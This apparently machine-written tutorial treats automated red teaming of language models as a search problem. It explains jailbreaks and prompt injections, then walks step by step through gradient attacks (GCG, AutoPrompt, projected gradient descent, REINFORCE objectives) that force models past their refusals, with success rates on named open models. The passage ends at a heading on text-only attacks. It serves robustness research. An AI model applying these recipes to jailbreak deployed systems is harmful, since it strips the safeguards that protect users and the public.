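# Automated red teaming as a search problem, with and without access to model weights

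## What does it mean to search for inputs that make a model fail?

Automated red teaming uses programs to find inputs that make an AI system fail, so that people can measure or fix the failures. The system is usually a large language model, a program that reads text and continues it, such as the model behind a chatbot. The failure may be an insult, a leaked phone number, a set of dangerous instructions, or an action that the user never asked for. The model under attack is called the target, and the person or program that proposes the inputs is called the attacker. The attacker is very often a language model too.

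*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red teaming to the 1960s, when the American military ran simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which describes red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. Unlike an ordinary user, a red teamer is trying to make the system fail.

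People can search for these inputs by hand. The AI company Anthropic released 38,961 attacks from its manual red teaming alongside *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). But human testers are expensive, which limits the number and variety of attacks they write, and the attacks they miss can cause harm after release. Microsoft prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse before releasing it in 2016, but users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft took Tay down and admitted to a "critical oversight" about that particular attack.

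### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most attacks on language models are called either jailbreaks or prompt injections, depending on who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the user is the victim. For example, a traveller might ask an assistant to compare hotels and get a warm recommendation for one because its page hid a line of text addressed to AI models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and adds that jailbreaks mostly concern content that could harm the public, while injections harm particular users, for instance by sending off their private data or deleting their files.

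People don't always use the terms this way. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people write "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user types instructions that compete with the application designer's, and reserves "indirect" for planted instructions. The distinction matters for a search because it determines which part of the model's input the attacker can write. A jailbreaker writes the whole message, while an injector may control only one paragraph of a document, surrounded by other people's text, and never sees the user's request.

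### An early automated red team

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave an early description of automated red teaming. One language model writes test questions, the target answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. The target was a chatbot made by giving Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a written preamble describing how the chatbot should behave. The attacker was Gopher without the preamble. The judge, the component that decides whether an attack succeeded, was a smaller version of Gopher trained to recognise offensive replies.

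The simplest version made little attempt to attack the chatbot. The attacker received the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and continued it repeatedly until it had produced half a million different questions, none of them written by a person. The judge marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies, 18,444 in all, as offensive.

The other versions fed these results back in:

- One put five of the earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, and favoured those that had drawn bad replies. The chance of picking a question was proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and $T$ was 0.1. A question with $r = 0.9$ was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to come up as one with $r = 0.1$.
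- Another trained the attacker further on the questions that had worked.
- The last used reinforcement learning: the attacker earns a reward when the reply is offensive, and training shifts its weights towards whatever earned the reward. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model held the process back.

Reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker mostly repeated one successful question, roughly what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

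Of the questions those human adversaries wrote, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% in the simplest automated version. So the program found inoffensive questions that led to bad answers, whereas people had tended to provoke the model. Perez and colleagues also listed the 100 noun phrases most likely to mark a reply as offensive, and 37 of them did not appear in the human dataset.

The search could find different kinds of failure when the judge changed. A rule that checked for 13 consecutive words from the training data found 1,709 replies that leaked training text in response to the same half-million questions. With a new prompt about phone numbers and a rule that recognised them, 100,000 questions produced 3,206 replies containing a phone number, and some of the numbers belonged to real people.

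These rates count what the judges flagged, and the researchers warn that such classifiers produce both false positives and false negatives. The rates also come from a chatbot that was prompted to behave well, so 3.7% doesn't indicate how often later, safety-trained models fail. Later work still uses the paper's arrangement of attacker, target and judge.

### The search problem

Suppose an operator instructs a chatbot never to say the word "heron". The attacker tries to find an input that makes the chatbot say it.

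Write $M$ for the target, $X$ for the set of inputs that the attacker may use, and $S$ for a score that measures how badly the target's output fails. The attacker looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in X} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,S(x, M(x))\,\big]$$

while sending at most $B$ inputs to the target. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce the forbidden word on one occasion and avoid it on the next. $B$ is the query budget.

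Most of the difficulty is in choosing $X$ and $S$. For the heron chatbot, $X$ might be every possible string of text, only sensible English questions, or one fixed question followed by any twenty tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes). Perez and colleagues kept to well-formed questions because these resemble what users will type. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) instead searches over system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and scores each one by a judge's danger rating from 0 to 1, averaged over a set of user queries. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) searches over programs that write attacks.

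The obvious $S$ for the heron chatbot is 1 if the reply contains the word "heron" and 0 if it does not. If a user asks how to get the area of a triangle from the lengths of its sides and the chatbot explains Heron's formula, the score is 1. That reply breaks the letter of the instruction, but the operator was probably thinking of birds. It is also unclear whether "herons", the word spelled out with hyphens, or a reply that merely quotes the user should count as a failure. Because only the score guides the search, the search will exploit any gap between the score and what the operator meant.

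In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) ran a real experiment of this kind. They defined an output as unsafe if and only if it contained "purple" or "Purple", so there was no dispute about the definition. They then trained three open models not to produce the word, using answers to questions that invited it, such as what colour red and blue make. On fresh questions of the same sort, the trained models avoided the word every time. Then they used the models' weights to search for strings of tokens to add to the questions. With these strings added, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. So the operator could not have learned much about what a determined search could find from a clean record on half a million ordinary questions, because the two procedures draw from different parts of $X$.

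The formula defines a single best input, which is all a real adversary needs. A tester who wants to repair the model needs many inputs of different kinds. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for a set of inputs $A$. It maximises the set's total score subject to three constraints: a cap on size, a minimum diversity, and a minimum coverage, where coverage is the share of failure categories in which at least one input scores above a threshold. A hundred rewordings of the triangle question would score well on raw count but fail the diversity constraint. *REPRO* (2026) searches for single prompts but optimises success, transfer between settings, detectability and length together.

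### How large the space is

Take the version in which the attacker adds twenty tokens to a fixed question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible additions is

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{90}.$$

No budget covers a meaningful fraction of this space. Nasr and colleagues mention a typical run of greedy coordinate gradient, a method that uses the target's weights, with 500 steps of 512 queries each for a string of exactly this length. That is 256,000 queries, or about one string in every $5 \times 10^{84}$. Trying every change of a single token in just one string would take more, about 640,000 queries.

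Searches still succeed, for two reasons. The attacker needs only one string that works, not the best one, and there may be a great many that work. Successes are also spread unevenly across the space, so it matters where the attacker looks, and a search method is mostly a way of deciding that. If a share $p$ of the attacker's proposals succeed, the first success takes $1/p$ tries on average. That is 27 questions for the simplest method of Perez and colleagues, where $p = 0.037$, and fewer than three for their most aggressive one. The two methods searched different parts of the same space of possible questions.

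### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues, who needed strong attacks to test twelve published defences, describe nearly all such methods as a loop of four steps. Against the heron chatbot it might go like this:

1. **Propose.** The attacker produces some candidate inputs, say fifty questions about ponds, wading birds and geometry.
2. **Score.** Each candidate goes to the target, and a judge turns the reply into a number.
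3. **Select.** The attacker keeps the few candidates with the best numbers.
4. **Update.** Something changes so that the next proposals will be better. It may be the pool of candidates, the instructions to the attacking model, or that model's weights.

The loop then starts again, and it ends when a candidate succeeds or the budget runs out.

The table shows how four very different attackers carry out these steps, following the account of Nasr and colleagues. The loss is a number that the search tries to lower, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the target says "heron". The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes when the input changes slightly, and computing it requires the weights.

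| Attacker | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | Use the gradient to pick token swaps that should lower the loss | Compute the actual loss after each swap | Keep the swap with the lowest loss | Make the swap and compute a new gradient |
| Evolutionary method | Alter or combine earlier inputs, often with a language model doing the rewriting | Have a classifier or a judge model rate the reply | Keep the highest scorers | Add them to the pool that supplies the next parents |
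| Trained attacker | Sample inputs from a language model | Turn the judge's rating into a reward | Pick out the inputs with high rewards | Shift the attacker's weights towards them |
| Human | Write or edit a message | Read the reply, or run an automatic check | Keep the most promising attempts | Think again about the strategy |

These terms make it easier to compare the methods of Perez and colleagues. Their half-million questions came from a loop with no update step, so no question depended on earlier ones. Putting successful questions into the prompt adds selection and a light update. Fine-tuning updates the weights once, and reinforcement learning updates them repeatedly. Reinforcement learning had the highest success rate, but also the greatest risk of producing many versions of the same question. Selection generally carries this risk because every round discards whatever did not score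 well, including lines of attack that would have led to different failures.

The loop is useful because it lets us say where two methods differ. It would fit any kind of trial and error, from a person typing prompts to a gradient computation, so the fit is not a discovery about language models.

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025), a survey of 129 papers, breaks the methods into different components. Its "searcher" has a state space, a search goal and a search operation. In the survey's analogy of a program exploring a graph, the nodes are the state space, a node with some wanted property is the goal, and moving to the next node is the operation. For attacks on language models, the survey defines the components as follows.

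- The state space consists either of whole prompts or of suffixes, strings of tokens that the attacker appends to a request. One suffix may work on many different requests.
- The goal is direct or a proxy. A direct goal scores the harmful output itself, by means of a classifier or a judge model. A proxy goal is something easier to measure that tends to go along with success, such as a reply that opens by agreeing.
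- The operation is continuous, as with gradient methods and reinforcement learning, or discrete, as when a genetic algorithm or a language model rewrites the text.

The goal in this scheme corresponds to the scoring step of the loop, and the operation covers the other three steps. The state space has no counterpart in the loop, which takes the set $X$ as given. The scheme is therefore better for noticing that two methods search different spaces, while the loop makes it easier to follow a method over time. Neither includes the budget.

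Lin and colleagues sort twenty published methods this way and point out that the parts can be recombined, so one could take the operation from one method and the goal from another to get a third that nobody has tried. They also note that a classifier used as a direct goal has biases from its own training data, which narrow what the search explores, and that the search may find ways to fool the classifier instead of the target. More accurate classifiers tend to be larger and slower, so the search completes fewer rounds in the same time. A proxy speeds up the search by shrinking the problem, but how well it tracks real success can vary a good deal between targets. Kim and colleagues used such a proxy when they searched for replies that began with "Purple", although the word would have counted anywhere in the reply.

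### What the attacker can see

The attacker learns about the target only when scoring candidate inputs or, with a gradient method, also when proposing them. How much it can learn depends on its level of access, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and architecture, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients of any internal value or output. Developers have this access to their own models, and so does anyone who downloads a model whose weights are public.

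At the second level, the attacker can send any input but sees only the probabilities, or the raw scores behind them, that the model assigns to each possible next token. Nasr and colleagues call this black-box access with logits. Grey-box access is a more convenient name because it distinguishes this attacker from one who sees only text. NIST uses these terms differently. Its black-box attackers may receive the model's confidence scores, and its grey-box attackers know something about the system itself, such as the architecture but not the weights.

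At the third level, the attacker sees only the generated text, like any user of a chat website. This is black-box access in the strict sense.

The levels of access differ in how much information they give the attacker. Suppose the attacker asks the heron chatbot two questions about a tall grey bird, and it answers both with the same polite sentence about not being able to name it. An attacker who sees only text learns only that neither question worked. An attacker who sees output scores might notice that, at the point where the name would have come, the probability of "heron" was 0.0001 after the first question and 0.003 after the second. The loss has dropped from 9.2 to 5.8, so the second question is the one to build on. An attacker with the weights can also use one gradient computation to estimate roughly, for every position in the input and every token in the vocabulary, whether swapping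 in that token would raise or lower that probability, before trying any of the swaps.

A text-only attacker can use a judge model to get graded scores, which the target doesn't provide. A reply that describes the bird's neck and fishing habits in detail but declines to name it is surely closer to failure than one that changes the subject, and a judge can score them 6 and 1. But those scores are the judge's assessment of the replies, whereas the probability of 0.003 came from the target itself.

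## How do a model's weights help to find an attack?

An attacker with the weights can compute gradients because a language model is a long chain of additions, multiplications and other simple functions, in which the weights are fixed numbers. A forward pass runs through the chain to turn an input into probabilities for the next token. A backward pass works back through it, using calculus, to find the gradient of the loss with respect to the input numbers. For images, this gradient is nearly all an attacker needs. Text is much harder to attack because an attacker can't change a token by a small amount.

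### Images and text

A digital image is a grid of brightness values that can change by small amounts, such as from 0.50 to 0.51. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel slightly would lower the loss. The attacker shifts each pixel slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, computes a new gradient and repeats. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* to attack open models that accept images as well as text. They started from random noise and allowed at most 500 steps, and every attempt made the model produce the rude phrase they had chosen.

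A model's vocabulary is a numbered list in arbitrary order. If "heron" is token 9,412, token 9,413 might be "invoice", and no token lies between them. Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and those numbers do have a gradient. But if the attacker nudges the embedding of "heron" in the direction that helps the attack, the result is almost certainly not the embedding of any token. Someone who runs the model can still feed it in, but a user could not type it.

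A model looks up each token's row in a table of embeddings, and this lookup has no gradient. The usual solution is to write each token as a one-hot vector. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the vector has 32,000 entries, all 0 except for a 1 in the token's own place. *ADAPT* (2026), which searches for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, explains that multiplying this vector by the table gives the same result as the lookup and does have a gradient.

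The gradient then contains one number for every token in the vocabulary. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ means lowering entry $a$ from 1 to 0 and raising entry $b$ from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_b} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_a}.$$

This treats the loss as linear between $a$ and $b$. But the gradient gives the slope only at $a$, and changing a whole token is a large enough step that the slope can change along the way.

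### HotFlip and AutoPrompt

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to fool a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four categories. The classifier labelled a story about the mood of optimism in Soweto as world news with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" made it label the story as science and technology with 95% confidence.

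HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible single-character change to a story from one forward pass and one backward pass through the classifier. Finding the best change by brute force would mean running the classifier once for each possibility. To make several changes in a row, HotFlip uses a beam search, which carries forward a handful of the most promising partly altered texts instead of only the best one. This method fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when a success required 90% confidence in the wrong category. Changing whole words was harder, and when the replacements had to keep a film review's meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues could fool a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

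HotFlip relies on the estimate, whereas *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses it only to draw up a shortlist. The aim was to find out what language models had already learned about, say, whether a film review is favourable, rather than to attack them. The test places a few "trigger" tokens and a blank after the review and checks which word the model puts in the blank. To choose the triggers, the search picks one trigger position, lists the $k$ tokens that the gradient ranks highest there, runs the model on each of them, and keeps the one that actually performs best.

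The search found prompts that worked better than handwritten ones. RoBERTa, a model of the time, classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly with these prompts, compared with 85.2% using a prompt the researchers wrote. The best trigger for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". A person would be very unlikely to write that, which is a reason to search by machine, but it is also hard to explain why the trigger works.

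### Searches that missed known answers

By 2023 there were several such methods, and Carlini and colleagues tried two of them on chatbots. ARCA, like AutoPrompt, uses gradients to help swap tokens. GBDA searches over blends of tokens. Each could change up to 30 tokens, and the aim was again to make the model produce a rude word or phrase. With the attacker's tokens placed after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training. On Vicuna, an open chatbot made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

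The attacks could have failed because Vicuna was robust or because they were weak. To find out, the researchers built test cases that they knew had solutions. After the word "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", but it may close the bracket instead if the name comes after an open one. The researchers ran huge numbers of short contexts through GPT-2 until they found some that produced such a rare continuation, with a probability of about one in a million. Then they tested whether the attacks could make GPT-2 produce the same continuation.

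ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. A search that misses about nine out of ten known solutions on an easy model can't establish that a harder model has no solutions. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed against chatbots like Vicuna, partly because the image attacks had shown that some input to the model's inner layers could produce almost any output.

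### Greedy coordinate gradient

The better attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appeared the same year in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023). It is "greedy" because it takes the best option at each step, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

The attacker first chooses a target text $t$ of $H$ tokens that the model should produce. For an input $x$, the loss is

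$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(t \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the target for the heron chatbot is "The bird is a heron", and the model gives the five words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.003, each given the words before it. Their product is about 0.0014 and the loss is 6.6, of which "heron" alone contributes 5.8. One forward pass yields all five probabilities, because the attacker supplies the earlier words of the target instead of waiting for the model to write them.

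In the standard set-up the attacker adds 20 tokens, the adversarial suffix, to the user's question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 there are 640,000 ways to swap one of them. A single step of GCG then goes as follows:

1. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at each position. That is a table of 640,000 numbers, one for every possible swap.
2. At each position, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative numbers, which makes 5,120 promising swaps.
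3. It draws 512 of these at random. Each gives a new suffix that differs from the current one in a single token.
4. It runs the model on all 512 and computes the actual loss of each.
5. It adopts the suffix with the lowest loss, and the next step starts from there with a new gradient.

So GCG tests fewer than one in a thousand of the possible swaps. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) points out that the gradient is used only to build the list of candidates. GCG adopts the best of the 512 candidates even if it is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can go up.

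GCG is very similar to AutoPrompt. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks a position first and runs all its tests there, whereas GCG spreads them over every position. Zou and colleagues call this change seemingly minor, but found that it had a surprisingly large effect for the same number of tests.

Nearly all the computation goes into the exact tests. A run of 500 steps needs 256,000 of them, plus about a thousand passes for the gradients. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, put the total at 2.57 million. This looks like a slip for 257,000, since their own comparison of computation only works with the smaller figure. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, counted 513,000 model evaluations for a run against two models at once.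 They estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision, where an attack on an image classifier may need one to five gradient computations.

### When the top-ranked swap is the wrong one

A toy example with invented numbers shows why GCG runs so many exact tests. Suppose that the attacker can change only the last word of the question to the heron chatbot, that the vocabulary has four words, and that the last word is currently "lamp". The loss counts only the word "heron", so it is 5.8.

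| Word | Gradient entry | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (current) | 0.4 | – | – | 5.8 |
| pond | −1.9 | −2.3 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| grey | −1.1 | −1.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| stilt | 0.2 | −0.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

The predicted change from replacing "lamp" with another word is that word's gradient entry minus the entry for "lamp". "Pond" ranks first and "grey" second, so HotFlip would pick "pond", which lowers the probability of "heron" from 0.0030 to 0.0022. A method that runs the model on both words finds that "grey" raises that probability to 0.018.

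*TAO-Attack* (2026) gives a geometric reason why the gradient can misrank replacement tokens. The predicted improvement is the distance from the old embedding to the new one, multiplied by the steepness of the slope and by how closely the move aligns with the downhill direction. Suppose the current token is "lamp" and the steepness is 1. If "pond" is 4.6 units away with an alignment of 0.5, it scores 2.3, while "grey", 1.6 units away with an alignment of 0.94, scores only 1.5. A long jump in a mediocre direction can therefore outrank a short one in a good direction, even though the slope at "lamp" is least reliable for long jumps. *TAO-Attack* gives priority to direction. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which looks for tokens that models handle strangely, keeps the search close to the current token, where the approximation is most accurate.

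*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) calls the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap. But the gradient only has to make good swaps more common in the shortlist than in the whole vocabulary, because the exact tests can then pick them out.

### What GCG found in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG and three earlier methods on two open chatbots with about 7 billion weights each, Vicuna and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Each method was allowed 20 tokens and 500 steps. In one test, the model had to output an exact string, 16 tokens long on average. In the other, the attacker added a suffix to a request that the model should refuse, and any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success. The table gives each method's success rate on 100 strings and 100 requests (called "behaviours" in the paper).

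| Method | Vicuna, exact strings | Vicuna, behaviours | Llama-2, exact strings | Llama-2, behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88 | 99 | 57 | 56 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 3 | 45 |
| PEZ | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| GBDA | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

GCG's 99 out of 100 is the best-known of these figures, but AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, reached 95, so the result is probably due more to Vicuna than to GCG. Vicuna was a weak target even in 2023, and the figure doesn't predict how later models would fare. The exact-string results distinguish the methods much better, because a model can comply with a request in many ways but can produce a given string in only one.

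GCG can also look for one suffix that works on many requests. It sums the gradients and losses across the requests, and includes each new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues trained a suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2. Suffixes of this kind also worked on some closed models.

GCG's suffixes usually read as gibberish, and Jain and colleagues found that a filter measuring how improbable the text was caught nearly all of them. When they added a term to the loss to favour natural text, the search could not satisfy both aims, and its success rate fell quickly. They remark that an image optimiser would be expected to handle such a combined aim with little trouble. GCG was a large advance on earlier methods, but it was still a weak optimiser by the standards of computer vision.

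### Blending tokens

GCG discards most of the information in the gradient because it can only replace one real token with another. A continuous relaxation instead lets each position in the suffix hold a blend of tokens, such as 60% "grey" and 40% "pond", represented by the weighted average of their embeddings. Blends can change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works on them, but the attacker still needs real tokens at the end.

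The simplest way to get real tokens is to replace each blend with its heaviest token, but Hu and colleagues found that the loss then rises sharply. The optimised blends tend to spread their weight over many tokens, so the heaviest one may not represent the mixture well. GBDA and PEZ, which scored zero on the exact strings, both optimise blends. GBDA feeds the model noisy samples that resemble single tokens, but it doesn't force the underlying blend to settle on one. PEZ converts its blends to real tokens each time before it runs the model.

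Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, got better results by correcting the blend after every gradient step. Suppose a step leaves one position with weights of 0.75 for "grey", 0.5 for "pond", 0.1 for "stilt" and 0.05 for "lamp". These add up to 1.4, so they no longer form a blend. The method replaces them with the nearest set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. It does this by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting any negative results to zero. Here the amount is 0.125, which leaves 0.625 for "grey", 0.375 for "pond" and zero for the other two.

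The correction removes weak candidates, and if the weight is still too evenly spread, a further correction concentrates it on fewer tokens. The method then takes the heaviest token at each position, computes the loss of that real suffix, and keeps the best one found so far, but the descent continues from the blend. In one run on Falcon, an open model with a vocabulary of about 65,000, the number of tokens still under consideration at each position fell to about ten.

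Geisler and colleagues report that projected gradient descent reached the same results as GCG up to ten times faster. After 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna, it had succeeded on 87% of prompts, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. Projected gradient descent ran 25 prompts in parallel and divided the time among them.

Hu and colleagues tighten the blends only as fast as the attack can bear. Their adaptive dense-to-sparse method limits the number of tokens in each blend to

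$$S = e^{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in the target text that the model still predicts wrongly. With eleven wrong predictions, $S$ is nearly 60,000, which exceeds a vocabulary of 32,000 and so imposes no limit. With one wrong prediction it is 2.7, and the method keeps three tokens at 14 of the 20 positions and two at the other six, chosen at random. When the model predicts the whole target correctly, $S$ is 1 and every blend has to become a single token. By then the change should be small. The method runs 16 searches from different random starts, for about 93% of GCG's cost, and Hu and colleagues report higher success rates than GCG's on three open models.

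Each of these papers tested its own method. *Claudini* (2026) compared 33 attacks on five open models, with equal computation for each attack. The task was to make the model output ten randomly chosen tokens, which is harmless. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so the task tests how well a method optimises. GCG reached an average loss of 4.43, projected gradient descent 4.44 and the dense-to-sparse method 4.47. AutoPrompt reached 9.24, and GBDA and PEZ about 11.

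The large speed advantage of relaxations disappears in this comparison, at least for random targets. Results also differed widely between models. The dense-to-sparse method reached a loss of 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1.78 for GCG, but on Llama-2 it reached only 6.63, compared with 4.15 for GCG. None of the three averages is good, since a model that was certain to produce the target would have a loss of zero. AI agents in the same study devised methods with less than half of GCG's average loss.

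Other relaxations differ mainly in how they push the blends towards single tokens. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, adds terms to the loss that control how widely each blend spreads and how far it is from its nearest real token.

### Aiming at an agreeable opening

All these methods need a target text, and for most failures there isn't an obvious one. A model can comply with a request it should refuse in many ways, and the attacker can't know in advance which wording it is most likely to produce. Zou and colleagues therefore targeted only the first few words of the reply, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They reasoned that a model that began this way would probably go on to comply. Restating the request matters because a suffix instructing the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also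 make "Sure" more likely.

Aiming at an opening takes little compute, since one forward pass gives its probability, whereas scoring a full reply requires the model to generate it token by token. But the attack can still fail when the opening is likely. With the heron chatbot, the attacker might aim at "Sure, the name of this bird is", bring its probability close to 1, and then get the reply "Sure, the name of this bird is something I have been asked not to mention."

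Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) report a real case of this in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. GCG found a suffix that made Gemma 1.1, an open Google model, begin its answer with the intended words more than 60% of the time, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. They call the objective inconsistent because a lower loss doesn't always mean a stronger attack, so even a perfect optimiser could find a suffix that fails. A tester who uses the resulting low success rate to measure the model's robustness may greatly overestimate how robust it is.

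The opening is also the same for every target model, however that model usually begins its answers. In *NonTextual Target Attack*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe that Llama-3 usually starts with "Here", so requiring "Sure" makes the search harder than it needs to be. They drop the fixed text, aim for any reply that a safety classifier would label unsafe, and report higher success rates in fewer steps.

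### Scoring what the model really says

Geisler and colleagues replace the opening with the quantity that the attacker cares about, the average score that a judge gives to the model's replies:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\big[R(y)\big].$$

Here $y$ is a reply drawn from the model and $R(y)$ is the judge's score, between 0 and 1. If the judge is well calibrated, the average score is the probability that the model fails on input $x$. This is the general search problem, with the judge's score as the measure of failure.

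The difficulty is in getting a gradient. A reply consists of tokens, and the judge's score doesn't change smoothly as the suffix changes. REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that is common in reinforcement learning, gets round this with an identity:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side contains no gradient of the judge. The attacker samples some replies, has the judge score them, and computes the gradient of each reply's log probability, as GCG does for a fixed target. The attacker then weights each gradient by its reply's score.

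To steady the estimate, the attacker subtracts from each score the average score of the other replies. Suppose that the heron chatbot gives three replies, and that a judge of how nearly each one names the bird scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The weights are then:

- $0.9 - (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.75$
- $0.2 - (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = -0.30$
- $0.1 - (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = -0.45$

The search now looks for swaps that make the best reply more likely and the other two less likely. The replies change as the suffix changes, and the search moves toward whichever kind of failure is easiest to produce in that model.

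At the start of an attack on a safety-trained model, nearly every sampled reply is a refusal, which gives the search little guidance. Geisler and colleagues therefore include the agreeable opening from the old objective as a suggested reply, along with a random reply, the model's most likely reply and, once there is one, the most likely harmful reply so far. The old objective is the special case in which the attacker uses only that opening and always scores it 1.

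They ran GCG with both objectives on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, without changing the attack's other settings. The table gives the success rates.

| Target | Agreeable opening | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 |

The same judge guided the search and scored the final attacks, so some of the gain could come from replies that the judge wrongly counted as successes. Geisler and colleagues looked at random examples and saw no systematic problem. In their version of projected gradient descent, a different HarmBench judge guided the search, and the success rate still rose on all five models, though only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

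The largest relative change came on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains the model to disrupt its own internal processing when it heads towards harmful output. Ordinary GCG, which aims at the opening of the reply, succeeded 2% of the time, and REINFORCE 23%. For requests where an attack on the undefended model had already worked, the researchers used the harmful reply from that attack as the suggestion, and the rate reached 50%. The defended model often began to stutter late in its replies, so these successes may be less useful to an attacker than they seem. Still, testing with ordinary GCG alone would have made the defence look almost unbreakable.

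Geisler and colleagues also tested how much the gradient contributes to the method. On Llama 3, they compared swaps chosen with the gradient against swaps chosen at random, selecting the best candidate with either the old objective or the new one. Under the same objective, random swaps consistently did worse, so the gradient does help. But random swaps with the new objective beat ordinary GCG, which uses the gradient with the old objective, by a wide margin. With 512 exact tests at every step, the choice of objective mattered more than how the swaps were proposed.

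Gradients still help when an attack must force exact text. In the *Claudini* comparison, where every method had to force the same random tokens, the gradient-free methods ended with average losses between 10.5 and 15.7, far higher than GCG's 4.43. Exact text leaves so few solutions that swapping tokens without gradients rarely finds one. A harmful reply can take many forms, and for attacks that accept any of them, much of the benefit came from the choice of objective. Scoring candidates with the REINFORCE objective requires the probabilities of whole replies but no backward pass.

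## How can a search work when only the model's replies are visible?

An attacker who sees only text has no gradient and no token probabilities from which to compute a loss, so the search needs another way to choose its next input. A second language model can read the failed attempt and the reply and write a better attempt, or a program can vary earlier inputs more or less at random and keep the variants that do best. The crudest search of this kind, Best-of-N, tries random variations of one request until one works.

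### PAIR

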